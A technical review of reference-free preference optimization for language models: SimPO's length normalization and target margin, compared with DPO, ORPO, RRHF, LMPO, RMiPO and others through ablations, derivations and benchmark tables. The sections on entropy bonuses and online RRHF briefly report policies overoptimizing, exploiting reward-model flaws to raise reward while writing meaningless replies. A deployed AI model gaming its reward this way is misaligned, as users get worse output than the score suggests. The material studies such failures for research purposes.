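In three of the four comparisons, averaging shortened the answers by 18 to 21%. In the fourth, Mistral-Instruct on AlpacaEval, the model trained on sums wrote slightly shorter answers, yet its raw win rate was 15 points lower, so excess length cannot explain the drop. Meng and colleagues report that removing the division by length led to long, repetitive output, and repetition would lower the win rate at any length. They do not count such answers, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from repetition.

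Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for the policy trained on summed log-probabilities, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. They treat a high value as a sign of length exploitation. SimPO's value is close to the starting model's, so averaging seems to have left an existing correlation in place. The correlation also doesn't reliably predict how long a model's answers will be. DPO has a higher value than SimPO, but its answers on AlpacaEval were shorter in both Mistral settings.

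The SimPO paper also plots the reward gap of training pairs against their difference in length. The policy trained on summed log-probabilities had negative gaps where the chosen response was shorter, and the paper concludes that it learned poorly from those pairs. But the paper computes the gaps from average log-probabilities, which this policy's loss did not use. By its own summed reward, the policy may have ranked many of those pairs correctly.

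Removing the division also changes the scale of the reward. In the worked pair, the summed gap would be −160 at $\beta = 2$, and a margin of 1.6 would hardly matter. At $\beta = 0.01$, the gap would be −0.8, and the same margin would be twice the size of the gap. The effect of a fixed $\gamma$ therefore depends on the reward's scale. Meng and colleagues list SimPO's $\beta$ for each setting but no separate value for the runs without the division, so poor tuning may account for part of the damage.

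Results from an earlier method, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), are a partial test of whether summing log-probabilities does harm. CPO also sums raw log-probabilities without a reference model, but it adds a fine-tuning loss that raises the probability of the chosen response. Meng and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for CPO. On Mistral-Instruct, its raw AlpacaEval win rate was 28.8%, well above the 19.7% of SimPO without length normalization. Its 22.6% on Arena-Hard slightly exceeded full SimPO's 21.0%. However, its AlpacaEval answers averaged 3,245 characters, and its length-controlled win rate was only 23.8%. On Mistral-Base, CPO did worse than SimPO without length normalization. The harm from summing evidently depends on the rest of the loss and on the starting model.

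Later tests also gave mixed results. *AMoPO* (2025) tests a method for optimizing several objectives at once without a reference model, using Qwen2.5 models. Removing length normalization lowered the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 58.5% to 40.5% for the 7B model and from 63.9% to 50.3% for the 14B model, but it lowered Arena-Hard results by only 2.4 and 1.4 points. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) added length normalization to a different preference loss. Average accuracy on tests of general ability improved, but AlpacaEval 2 win rates did not improve significantly. That loss already normalizes scores within each batch, which may limit the harm from differences in length.

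### Why the ablation is weak evidence about DPO

In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities cancels most of the sum's growth with length. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has the same weight, regardless of length. Without the division by length, SimPO starts with the worked pair misranked by 80 nats.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.02 per token and the rejected response −1.19. Relative to the reference, the policy then gains 0.02 per token over the chosen response's 200 tokens and loses 0.01 per token over the rejected response's 100 tokens. The log-ratios are 4 and −1, so DPO ranks the pair correctly by 5 nats, although the policy's summed log-probabilities favor the rejected response by 80.

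Dividing by length can even have opposite direct effects in the two methods. Raw log-probabilities are negative, so their sum penalizes every extra token, and averaging removes that penalty. DPO's log-ratio is positive when training has made an answer more probable, and averaging then removes an advantage of long answers. Zhao and colleagues describe dividing a reward $r$ by length as equivalent to subtracting $\alpha|y|$, with an $\alpha$ that may depend on the prompt. Setting the two expressions equal gives

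$$\alpha = \frac{r\,(|y|-1)}{|y|^2}$$

This $\alpha$ depends on both the prompt and the answer, and it is negative whenever $r$ is negative. SimPO's rewards are negative, so the supposed length penalty is a length bonus.

Results from the two Mistral settings support this distinction. Meng and colleagues report a strong length bias in the preference data for Mistral-Base, but comparable lengths for chosen and rejected responses in the data for Mistral-Instruct. When they removed averaging, the length-controlled win rate lost about 45% of its value on Mistral-Base and 40% on Mistral-Instruct. The loss on Mistral-Instruct should have been much smaller if averaging mainly corrected a bias in the labels. The filter described earlier could produce losses in both settings, because it requires only that the answers within a pair differ in length. When Meng and colleagues added averaging to DPO itself,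 it helped only on Mistral-Base.

Removing averaging from a loss that includes a reference model had a smaller effect. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a loss that combines averaging, a blend of reference model and constant margin, and a weight that varies by pair. Without averaging, the length-controlled win rate fell from 51.7% to 45.7%, a relative drop of about 12%. The raw win rate fell from 47.9% to 42.4%, and answers became 12% longer. The comparison is rough because Meng and colleagues used different models and data, but it suggests that averaging helps in such a loss, though much less than SimPO's ablation implies.

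### Averages before SimPO, and the argument from decoding

Averaging log-probabilities is older than preference training of chatbots. In beam search, a text generator keeps and compares several candidate outputs. A plain sum of log-probabilities would favor short candidates, so generators usually divide it by length. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, cited this practice when they trained summarization models to give better summaries a higher normalized log-probability. Their formula divides the sum by $|y|^{\alpha}$, which gives the plain sum at $\alpha = 0$ and the average at $\alpha = 1$.

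In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) adapted that ranking loss to human preferences and scored each answer by its plain average log-probability. Whenever a worse answer has a higher average than a better one, the loss grows by the difference. They left out the earlier loss's margins because they got good results without them and found them time-consuming to tune. They also added a fine-tuning loss on the best answer. In a human comparison on the HH dialogues, their 7B model won 27 times against one trained with reinforcement learning, tied 48 and lost 25.

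*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) converts the average into a probability-like number, $P = \exp(\text{average log-probability})$, and compares the odds $P/(1-P)$ of the two answers. In the worked pair, $P$ is 0.37 for the chosen response and 0.30 for the rejected one, and the logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.30. ORPO puts this logarithm into a logistic loss and, like RRHF, adds a fine-tuning loss. Zhao and colleagues show that the preference part of the loss is close to length-normalized DPO without a reference model, with $\beta$ equal to $1/(1-P)$ for the rejected response. Here that $\beta$ is 1.43, which gives a gap of 0.29. Using odds instead of probabilities makes a difference only because of the averaging, since the full probability of a 100-token answer is so close to zero that its odds would be practically the same number.

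Both methods scored below SimPO in the tests by Meng and colleagues, so averaging alone does not explain SimPO's results. The fine-tuning loss may have lowered their scores, since adding such a loss to SimPO in a later Llama 3 run reduced its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

Meng and colleagues justify the average by saying that it approximates the quantity that guides generation. This is true of beam search with length normalization, but not of the decoding methods in their own evaluation. They sampled answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 for AlpacaEval 2, and for Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Neither method searches for the answer with the highest average. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4, and that the most probable next token has probability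 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A, although the path through B has the higher average log-probability, −0.51 against −0.86.

When a model samples without temperature adjustment, the log-probability of a particular answer is the sum of its token log-probabilities. In the worked pair, the policy is $e^{80}$ times as likely to produce the exact text of the rejected response as that of the chosen one. The policy can still write long answers, because there are vastly more possible long answers than short ones. Its output length depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, so neither the sum nor the average for a single answer determines it.

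Meng and colleagues also found that, in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranks correctly, the rejected answer has the higher average log-probability. SimPO eliminates this disagreement by definition because it uses the average as its reward. The disagreement is a defect in DPO only if raising the average leads to better sampled answers, and that claim needs evidence.

### A judge whose reward grows with length

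Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives a different argument, intended for data that a model has labeled. Suppose the judge's reward is proportional to length:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = |y|\, r^*(x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is the quality per token that the policy should learn. Malladi sets $r^*$ equal to $\log \pi(y \mid x)/|y|$ and puts the difference between two such values into the Bradley-Terry loss. This gives SimPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ and no margin.

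Malladi presents this as an intuition and acknowledges having worked backward from the answer. The weak step is the use of the Bradley-Terry model. The labels come from the judge, so the natural model for them is $\sigma\big(r_{\text{judge}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{judge}}(x,y_l)\big)$. Malladi defines $r_{\text{judge}}$ as equal to $\log \pi$, so this model uses the summed log-probability, not the average. The average would suit labels generated from $r^*$, which nobody has, and Malladi concedes that there is no reason to think $r^*$ follows the Bradley-Terry model.

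The signs do not match either. Multiplying $r^*$ by length gives a judge that favors long answers only if $r^*$ is positive. An average log-probability is never positive, and when it is negative, the resulting judge favors short answers.

Dividing by length also does not correct a biased label. Suppose the per-token reward $r^*$ is 0.010 for a 200-token answer and 0.015 for a 100-token one. The judge's total rewards are 2 and 1.5, so it prefers the long answer 62% of the time, although the short one is better per token. When the long answer is preferred, SimPO raises its average log-probability relative to the short one's. R-DPO treats the pair differently because its length term accounts for part of the label.

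Malladi also points out that $r^*$ is the average reward per token, which connects SimPO to a branch of reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward instead of total reward. That goal makes sense for tasks that never end, where the total can be infinite. But a written answer ends, and a good one may need many tokens that each add little reward.

Padding can also raise an average. Adding 50 very predictable tokens, at −0.1 nats each, to the rejected response in the worked pair lowers its sum from −120 to −125 but raises its average from −1.2 to −0.83, above the chosen response's average. SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so this weakness may do little harm unless the data contain such padding.

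### Entropy in place of a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, look for a foundation like DPO's. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}$, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

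In this formula $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, so the reward equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO, leaving

$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

This loss sums log-probabilities, as did the ablation that performed so badly. The derivation gives a reason to drop the reference model, but Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalization and the margin are empirical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

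Even the argument for dropping the reference model needs an assumption about length. $Z(x)$ sums $\exp(r/\alpha)$ over all possible answers, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each extra position multiplies the number of answers by 32,000. For the sum to be finite, the reward must typically fall by more than about $10.4\alpha$ per token. Malladi also raises the problem of endless answers for DPO, but bounded rewards are enough to keep DPO's $Z(x)$ finite because it weights each answer by its reference probability, and these probabilities sum to one.

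Çağatan and Akgün then tested the entropy bonus in online training, where the policy generates new answers as it learns and a separate reward model scores them. They used Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on the TL;DR summaries. They divided the entropy term by length because a longer answer could otherwise get a larger bonus. For comparison, they trained models with the usual KL penalty.

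At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training with the KL penalty was stable, but with the entropy bonus the policies overoptimized, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At $10^{-7}$, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably, but the 1B model did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8B model overoptimized at every setting of the bonus, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and never improved on its starting point. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain why the 2.8B model did worst.

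As a policy drifts from the reference model, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus can instead reward further drift, because it grows as the policy's answers become less probable.

Yuan and colleagues had seen a similar failure with averaged log-probabilities in 2023. When they trained RRHF on answers from the current policy, refreshed every 32 steps, the reward rose from −1.18 before training to 0.34, but the model wrote friendly, meaningless replies. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86 and largely restored fluency. Dividing by length did not prevent the failure in either study, and a reference model did much more to keep training stable.

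SimPO learns from fixed pairs, so these failures are not direct evidence against it, but they suggest that it relies on fixed data and small learning rates for some of the stability that a reference model would provide. In an offline test, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO at $10^{-6}$, a learning rate that works for DPO, and it overoptimized at every margin they tried. It performed much better at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports overoptimization both with and without a reference model, and attributes it to a lack of "reward normalization". In that paper, the term refers to a separate constraint on the rewards, added to both SimPO and DPO, rather than to division by length.

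## The target margin, fixed and adaptive

In the 2024 ablations by Meng and colleagues, SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ mattered less than length normalization. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.7 points on one 7B model and by 1.2 on another. Higher scores have been reported for newer methods that vary the margin from pair to pair, but most also change other parts of the loss.

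### Hinge, square and logistic losses

Margins in preference losses are older than SimPO. SLiC-HF, a direct alignment method from 2023, uses a hinge loss, which Meng and colleagues write as

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

SLiC-HF combines a hinge loss on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The hinge loss falls linearly as the gap widens and reaches zero when the chosen response's log-probability is higher by $\delta$. Beyond that point, the pair no longer affects the hinge loss. Because the log-probabilities are summed over tokens, a difference in length can change the gap by much more than $\delta$. In the worked pair from the previous section, the summed gap is −80, so changing $\delta$ from 0 to 2 makes little difference.

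Meng and colleagues searched values of $\tau$ for IPO from 0.01 to 1, which correspond to targets from 50 nats down to 0.5. Because the loss is squared, it penalizes a gap above the target as much as one equally far below it, so IPO pulls gaps that exceed the target back toward it.

The three losses differ in how strongly they push a gap wider (minus the slope of each loss):

| Loss | Gap 2 below the target | Gap at the target | Gap 2 above the target |
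|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | 1 | drops from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Logistic with a margin (SimPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Square (IPO) | 4 | 0 | −4 |

When the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses reaches SimPO's target margin, the pair's gradient weight is half its maximum. The weight keeps shrinking as the difference grows but never reaches zero, so the margin is not a threshold beyond which the pair stops affecting training.

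Pulling gaps back to the target can do serious harm. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a loss that also squares the distance to a target but almost switches off once a pair has passed it. Llama 3 8B trained with this loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. Without the switch, the loss pulled large gaps back and the win rate was 21.7%, below the starting model's 24.0%. IPO did better than this in the same comparison, with a win rate of 40.6% against 51.9% for DPO, so the damage must also depend on the target and the reward.

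Meta used a different kind of margin for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models. According to *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025), Meta applied the margin when training the reward model, the separate scoring model in classical RLHF, and based it on graded preference scores. A strong preference therefore required a wider gap than a slight one.

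### What the margin does to a pair

In the worked pair, whose averages are −1.0 and −1.2, the reward gap is 0.4 at $\beta = 2$. Without a margin, the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 0.40. A margin of $\gamma = 1$ raises the weight to $\sigma(0.6)$, or 0.65.

Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ gives the target in nats per token, here 0.5. A gap of that size means that a typical token in the chosen response is about 1.65 times as probable as one in the rejected response. The settings that Meng and colleagues arrived at by tuning cover a wide range:

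| Setting | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Target, nats per token | Ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |

The margin raises every pair's weight, but by a larger factor for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight of a pair that the policy misranks by 2 rises from 0.88 to 0.95, or 8%. The weight of a tied pair rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and that of a pair ranked correctly by 4 rises from 0.018 to 0.047, more than two and a half times as much. A uniform increase would change little, because Adam, the optimizer that Meng and colleagues used, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. The main effect of a margin is therefore to give correctly ranked pairs a larger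 share of each update.

### Probabilities that do not add up to one

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that answer A beats B and the chance that B beats A add up to one, but a positive margin makes the total smaller. For two answers with equal rewards and $\gamma = 1$, each order has a probability of $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27, so the total is about 0.54.

Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call a constant like the target margin a home advantage. In sports, the home team is known before the match, so the two sides' chances of winning still add up to one. SimPO always gives the advantage to the rejected response, which is known only after someone has labeled the pair. Li and colleagues make this explicit by defining the losing response as the home team.

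The missing 0.46 could stand for ties. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model has this form, with a threshold that the difference between two competitors must exceed for either to win. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate their margins to that model. But a preference pair always has a winner, so a likelihood for such data would have to account for the missing ties. Khorasani and colleagues therefore describe their losses as surrogates for the event that one answer beats the other by a margin, not as likelihoods of the labels. The same description fits SimPO's loss, whose margin is a training device.

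Developers cannot set the target margin $\gamma$ by minimizing the training loss, because a smaller $\gamma$ always gives a lower loss. They have to choose it by some other measure, and if that measure is a chat benchmark, the margin is fitted to that benchmark.

A margin also exaggerates preferences. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time and the data contain both labels in that proportion. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. With $\gamma = 1$, the minimum is at a gap of 0.73, or a 67% preference, and with $\gamma = 1.6$ it is at 1.09, or 75%.

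This supports the worry that margins contribute to confident errors. A mislabeled pair also influences training for longer, because its weight fades more slowly as the policy learns the wrong order. However, the calculation only covers the implicit reward, and a model with exaggerated rewards won't necessarily state false facts more confidently. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the policy's probabilities well calibrated, but leave it to future work.

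### Setting the margin to zero

Meng and colleagues ran the ablation on the same two Mistral settings in which they had tested averaging. All figures are win rates in percent:

| Setting | Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SimPO, $\gamma = 1.6$ | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Base | SimPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-Base | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
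| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |

The margin clearly helped on Mistral-Base. Setting it to zero lowered the raw win rate even more than the length-controlled one, so the adjustment for length did not create the gain. On Mistral-Instruct, all three drops are about the size of the noise. This comparison suggests that the model benefited little from a margin, but a small effect is unsurprising because the margin removed was only 0.3.

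The two tuned values, 0.3 and 1.6, are the lowest and highest that Meng and colleagues tried, so better ones may lie outside that range. Both fall outside the interval they recommend for general use, 0.5 to 1.5, so someone who follows the recommendation may well get a smaller benefit than the best rows of the table show.

When Meng and colleagues raised the target margin $\gamma$, the length-controlled win rate rose at first and then fell, even though reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, kept rising. The reward gaps also spread out, and the average log-probability of chosen responses dropped.

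Both trends are possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Training can widen this difference by lowering both answers' probabilities, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers that are not compared in the data, and some of these may be worse than either. Reward accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing $\gamma$.

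### The scale factor as a filter

The effect of a given $\gamma$ also depends on $\beta$. Let $d$ be the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities. SimPO pushes $d$ upward with a strength of

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$$

Fan and colleagues point out that $\beta$ does more than scale this push. With $\gamma = 0$, raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 increases the push from 4.6 to 9.9 for a pair misranked by 0.5 nats per token, but reduces it from 0.38 to 0.07 for a pair ranked correctly by the same amount. A large $\beta$ thus filters out pairs that the policy already separates well. If $\gamma$ rises in proportion to $\beta$, keeping the target per token fixed, the loss approaches a hinge, with an almost constant push below the target and almost none above it.

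Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue instead that $\beta$ merely rescales gradients while $\gamma$ largely determines where training settles, so $\gamma$ is the parameter to adapt. Fan and colleagues have the better account of the mathematics. In Liao and Zheng's own condition for a settled policy, $\beta$ also appears inside the logistic function, so changing it alters the relative weights of the pairs and, in general, the solution.

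Their experiment on $\gamma$ is less convincing. They trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on two kinds of pairs and had a GPT-4 model judge the results. On pairs with a small gap between the answers, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with a large gap, the same change lowered it only from 31.5% to 30.2%. They conclude that the effect of the margin depends on the data.

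However, they used $\beta = 2$ for the first kind of pair and $\beta = 10$ for the second, so the per-token targets ran from 3 down to 0.5 nats for the first and from 0.6 down to 0.1 nats for the second. In the run that collapsed, the target required a typical token of the chosen response to be 20 times as probable as one of the rejected response. No run on the large-gap data used a comparable target, so the difference in $\beta$ could explain the whole result.

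### Margins based on the strength of a preference

A fixed margin requires the same gap whether the chosen response is slightly or much better. ODPO (DPO with an offset), a 2024 method, instead uses a margin that reflects the difference in quality between the two responses.

This only makes sense if graded labels are informative. Khorasani and colleagues tested that on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people rate how strongly they prefer one answer. They held out one person's judgment at a time and kept the cases where the others agreed on the winner. The held-out person chose the same winner in 96.4% of cases when the others' preference was weak, and in 100% when it was strong. The labels are informative, but even weak preferences were highly reproducible in these cases.

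For training, Khorasani and colleagues set the margin to 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, these margins correspond to 20, 40 and 60 nats of summed log-ratio. They also divide by a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt:

$$\frac{\Delta - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

This expression replaces the reward gap inside the loss. Here $\Delta$ is DPO's reward gap, $k$ is the strength of the preference, and $\tau$ is a constant, usually 1. The scale $q$, which ranges from 0.5 to 2, changes how strongly the loss responds when the gap misses its target, without moving the target. If a pair falls short of its target by 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude 1.76 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.31 at $q = 2$.

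Estimating the scale takes extra training. Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and trained five auxiliary policies, each on four of the parts. They used each policy to score the pairs it had not seen. They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt which scale best fitted the differences between those scores and the margins, and kept the network fixed while training the final policy. They aim to discount prompts on which preferences are uncertain, but they do not claim that $q$ measures disagreement among people. It may also reflect the difficulty of a prompt or errors of the auxiliary policies.

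The study trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3 and compared the results with its own DPO model. The Skywork reward model judged the answers to 800 prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged a separate test on AlpacaEval.

| Margin by strength | Length normalization | Learned scale | Win rate against DPO (95% interval) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 50% by definition | 16.4% |
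| yes | no | no | 54.8% (51.4 to 58.2) | 15.7% |
| yes | no | yes | 55.8% (52.4 to 59.2) | 17.0% |
| yes | yes | no | 56.6% (53.1 to 60.0) | 17.8% |
| yes | yes | yes | 65.3% (62.0 to 68.6) | 21.6% |

The margin alone gave a small gain on the first measure and none on the second. ODPO did no better on the first measure, scoring 52.8% with an interval that includes 50%, and it scored 17.3% on AlpacaEval. Neither kind of margin had a clear effect with a 1B model. The large gain came from combining length normalization with the learned scale, although each added little alone.

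The table does not show whether that combination needs a margin, because no row uses length normalization without a margin. Each model comes from a single training run, and the intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. The third and last rows differ in more than length normalization, because the scale came from auxiliary 1B models in the third row and from 8B models in the last.

Khorasani and colleagues also varied the margin for a 1B model on an older dataset, HelpSteer2, without length normalization. The win rate was 54.5% with $\tau = 0.5$, 60.3% with $\tau = 1$ and 54.2% with $\tau = 1.5$. With 224 prompts, each figure is uncertain by more than 6 points either way. They also fitted the scale at $\tau = 1$ and reused it for the other two values, which may have favored $\tau = 1$.

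### Margins computed from the policy's own probabilities

Most preference datasets do not record strength. Several methods therefore derive the margin from the policy itself.

Li and colleagues do this in Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization (LMPO), which keeps SimPO's averaged reward and uses

$$m = (1 - p_w)\big(1 - (p_w - p_l)^5\big), \qquad p = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\cdot\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2|y|}\Big)$$

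LMPO then standardizes $m$ to a mean of zero and multiplies it by a constant $\lambda$. In the worked pair, $p_w$ is 0.47 and $p_l$ is 0.17. The fifth power makes the second factor almost 1, so $m$ is close to $1 - p_w$, or 0.53. If the chosen response had 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, with the same averages, $p_w$ would be 0.22 and $m$ would be 0.78. LMPO thus gives larger margins to pairs whose chosen response is shorter, as R-DPO does with its length penalty.

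The results on Mistral-Base follow from this. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1, the length-controlled win rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%, but the raw win rate rose only from 14.6% to 14.9%. The average answer became 23% shorter. As with R-DPO, a steady raw win rate with shorter answers counts in the method's favor, but nearly all of the gain depends on the adjustment for length. SimPO, which Li and colleagues retrained, had a higher raw win rate (16.5%) and a slightly higher Arena-Hard score.

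The pattern reversed on Llama-3-Base, where LMPO scored 30.1% on Arena-Hard against 26.9% for SimPO, with answers 27% longer. Li and colleagues also tested five variants of the margin on this model. Across LMPO and these variants, the win rate never fell as answers got longer, rising from 22.5% at 630 tokens to 30.1% at 1,114. Arena-Hard does not adjust for length, so the comparison cannot show which margin is best. Li and colleagues suggest that the unusual length came from a tokenizer fault that sometimes adds a second start marker.

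They also designed the margin to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. But in the Mistral runs, that probability fell faster with a larger $\lambda$, much as it had with a larger $\gamma$ in SimPO.

Fan and colleagues replace $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a single target $\xi$ for a relative gap. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the two average log-probabilities, the gap is

$$\frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

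This ratio lies between −1 and 1, and any common scale factor cancels. In the worked pair it is 0.2/2.2, or 0.09. To reach a target of 0.35 while the chosen response stays at −1.0, the rejected response would have to fall from −1.2 to about −2.1. For a target of 0.9 it would have to fall to −19, a value so extreme that $\xi$ no longer works as a target and only keeps the pair in training.

Fan and colleagues compute the gaps under the starting model and set $\xi$ to their 95th percentile if a strong reward model labeled the data, or their 99.9th if a weaker one did. The resulting models beat SimPO in all four settings tested, by 1.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate and 0.9 to 4.4 points of raw win rate.

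Choosing the wrong percentile can severely degrade the model. On Llama 3 data with strong labels, moving to the 99.9th percentile cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Fan and colleagues present the rule as following from the distribution of gaps, but their two Llama 3 datasets have nearly identical distributions, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35. One dataset still gets a target of 0.90 and the other 0.35, because the choice depends on knowing which reward model labeled the pairs.

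RMiPO, the method of Liao and colleagues, measures how much the prompt raises an answer's probability:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

The pointwise mutual information between a prompt and a response is low when the response is a stock phrase that is likely after any prompt. RMiPO subtracts the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. If the difference is zero or negative, the pair gets the largest margin. As the difference grows, the margin decays exponentially toward a minimum. With margins between 0 and 1, a difference of 1 would give a margin of 0.37, and a difference of 3 would give 0.05.

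RMiPO therefore gives the largest margins to pairs that look ambiguous, whereas ODPO and Llama 2's reward model give the largest margins to clear pairs. The two approaches do not strictly contradict each other, because a pair can be clear to the labelers and ambiguous to the policy. But RMiPO cannot detect when a pair is ambiguous because its answers are equally good, and a large margin then forces apart answers that should stay close.

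RMiPO's length-controlled win rates were 0.8 to 6.0 points above SimPO's in four settings. The SimPO figures match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so differences in training setup may explain part of the lead. SimPER has no margin and no parameters to tune, and it uses perplexity (a measure derived from the average log-probability) as its reward. In the same comparison, it scored within 0.6 points of RMiPO in every setting and slightly higher in one.

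Fan and colleagues, by contrast, cite SimPER as evidence that margins are important. In their run on Mistral-Instruct, SimPER reached 24.3% and their method reached 33.2%. Liao and colleagues report 37.8% for SimPER on the same starting model. Fan and colleagues trained SimPER with the learning rate they used for their method, so poor tuning may account for its low score. The 13.5-point gap between the two SimPER results is larger than any gain these papers attribute to an adaptive margin.

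### No margin for shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often write far more intermediate steps than a problem needs. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to shorten this reasoning. They had a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer each mathematics question 16 times and kept only the questions it got right every time. For each question, the shortest answer became the chosen response and the longest became the rejected one. Training on about 800 examples for 50 steps was enough to shorten the model's reasoning.

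Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO) uses a Bradley-Terry loss with the margin set to zero so that training converges earlier. A pair counts as converged when the logistic function is close to 1. The function reaches 0.9 at a gap of 2.2 without a margin and 3.2 with a margin of 1.

| Method | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
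| Before training | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| SimPO | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

SimPO, the only method in the table with a margin, shortened answers least. That fits the argument for a zero margin, but SimPO also averages log-probabilities, and LCPO uses a different reward from either of the others. At any given gap, a margin makes the gradient from a pair stronger, so removing it cannot explain why LCPO learned to be brief in so few steps. A zero margin makes the gradient fade sooner, which may help keep accuracy steady once answers are short enough.

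### Evidence beyond chat win rates

Tasks with checkable answers can test whether a margin improves a model without relying on a judge. Fan and colleagues trained a 7B model to turn questions into database queries and ran each query to check the result. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 68.7% with SimPO and to 69.0% with their method. Preference training clearly helped, but the two methods scored almost the same, and both use a margin. Fan and colleagues did not train a version without one, so these results do not show whether the margin itself helped.

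Liao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, RMiPO scored 69.1, SimPO 65.0, and DPO, which has no explicit margin, 67.6. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the three methods scored between 8.5 and 9.0. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, RMiPO scored 3.5, below SimPO's 5.8.

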